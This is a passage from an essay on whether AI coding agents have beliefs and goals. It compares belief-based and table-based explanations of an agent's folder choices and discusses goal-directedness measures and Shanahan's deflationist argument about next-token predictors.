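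The same arithmetic works for the wrong-folder example. Suppose we observe ten moments at which the agent could work in either folder, five while it is adding tests and five while it is renaming the variable. It works in folder A the first five times and in folder B the other five. A table with a separate entry for each moment gives each folder a probability of 1/2 every time, so it gives the whole sequence a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001. A description with one unknown belief (the tests are in A or in B), two known goals and a 5% chance of a slip at each step gives the sequence a probability of 1/2 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.30. If the two descriptions were equally likely at the start, the one with the belief is now about 300 times more likely than the table. The rule "It always works in folder A" is shorter than either, but it is wrong half the time.

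The result of such a test depends on which descriptions the researchers include. If their list of goals had contained "stay next to a wall", the wall-following triangle might well have counted as an agent. If their tables had used the triangle's exact position, the device description could have captured other paths. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge.

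*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a related measure. It takes a candidate goal, written as a utility function that gives each outcome a value, and scores how accurately a system's behaviour can be predicted by assuming that the system has this goal and assuming as little else as possible. A high score means that the system's success at the goal is unlikely to be an accident. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems in this definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from internal states.

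That conclusion is stronger than the practical question requires. An observer chooses which descriptions to compare, but the agent's behavior determines which one best predicts the next output. An engineer can therefore compare "it takes the tests to be in folder A" with a list of rules without settling whether the agent has goals in some absolute sense.

### Whether a next-token predictor can have beliefs

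All of this could seem irrelevant if language models are the wrong kind of thing to have beliefs. Shanahan gives a careful version of that argument. A network by itself only predicts sequences of tokens. It may "know" that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but that is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He illustrates the difference with a nursery rhyme. Someone can know that "little" comes after "Twinkle, twinkle", but there is no such thing as knowing that twinkle twinkle little.

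*Deflating Deflationism* sets two conditions for an argument of this kind. The explanation in terms of next-token prediction must be incompatible with the explanation in terms of belief, and it must be the better of the two.

It is hard to show that explaining a model's output as next-token prediction competes with explaining it in mental-state words, because the two explanations may describe the same events at different levels. A neuroscientist can explain in terms of nerve cells why Ann took her umbrella, but few people would conclude that she didn't believe it was raining. "Predicting the next token" is also a very general description of a task. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, and predicting what follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic problem. A network that has learned to predict such texts may have learned to solve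 the problems in them.

The token explanation also does badly on the second condition, because it would fit any output. Whether the coding agent edits folder A or folder B, it has produced a series of likely tokens. *Deflating Deflationism* therefore argues that people apply the token explanation, not the mental one, only in retrospect. It grants that reports of experience are different, because the model's training competes with actual feeling as an explanation for them.

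These replies answer the claim that a network can't have beliefs because it "only" predicts tokens, but they don't answer all of Shanahan's argument. He also thinks that having beliefs in the full sense requires being able to check words against the world and change one's mind based on what one finds. A bare network can't do this, and neither could the simple question-answering systems he was discussing in 2022 and 2023. He acknowledged that the case for treating a system as a believer is stronger when it can consult outside sources, but he remained cautious because such systems still don't share a world with us as other people do.

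Coding agents now do at least some of what he asked for. An agent may run the tests in folder A, find that they refer to functions nobody has used for a year, look elsewhere, and move its new test to folder B. If it also leaves folder B alone when a later task requires it not to change the tests, it has corrected more than a habit of writing "A" after "the tests are in folder". An association between words alone would not lead the agent to use a folder for one task and avoid it for another.
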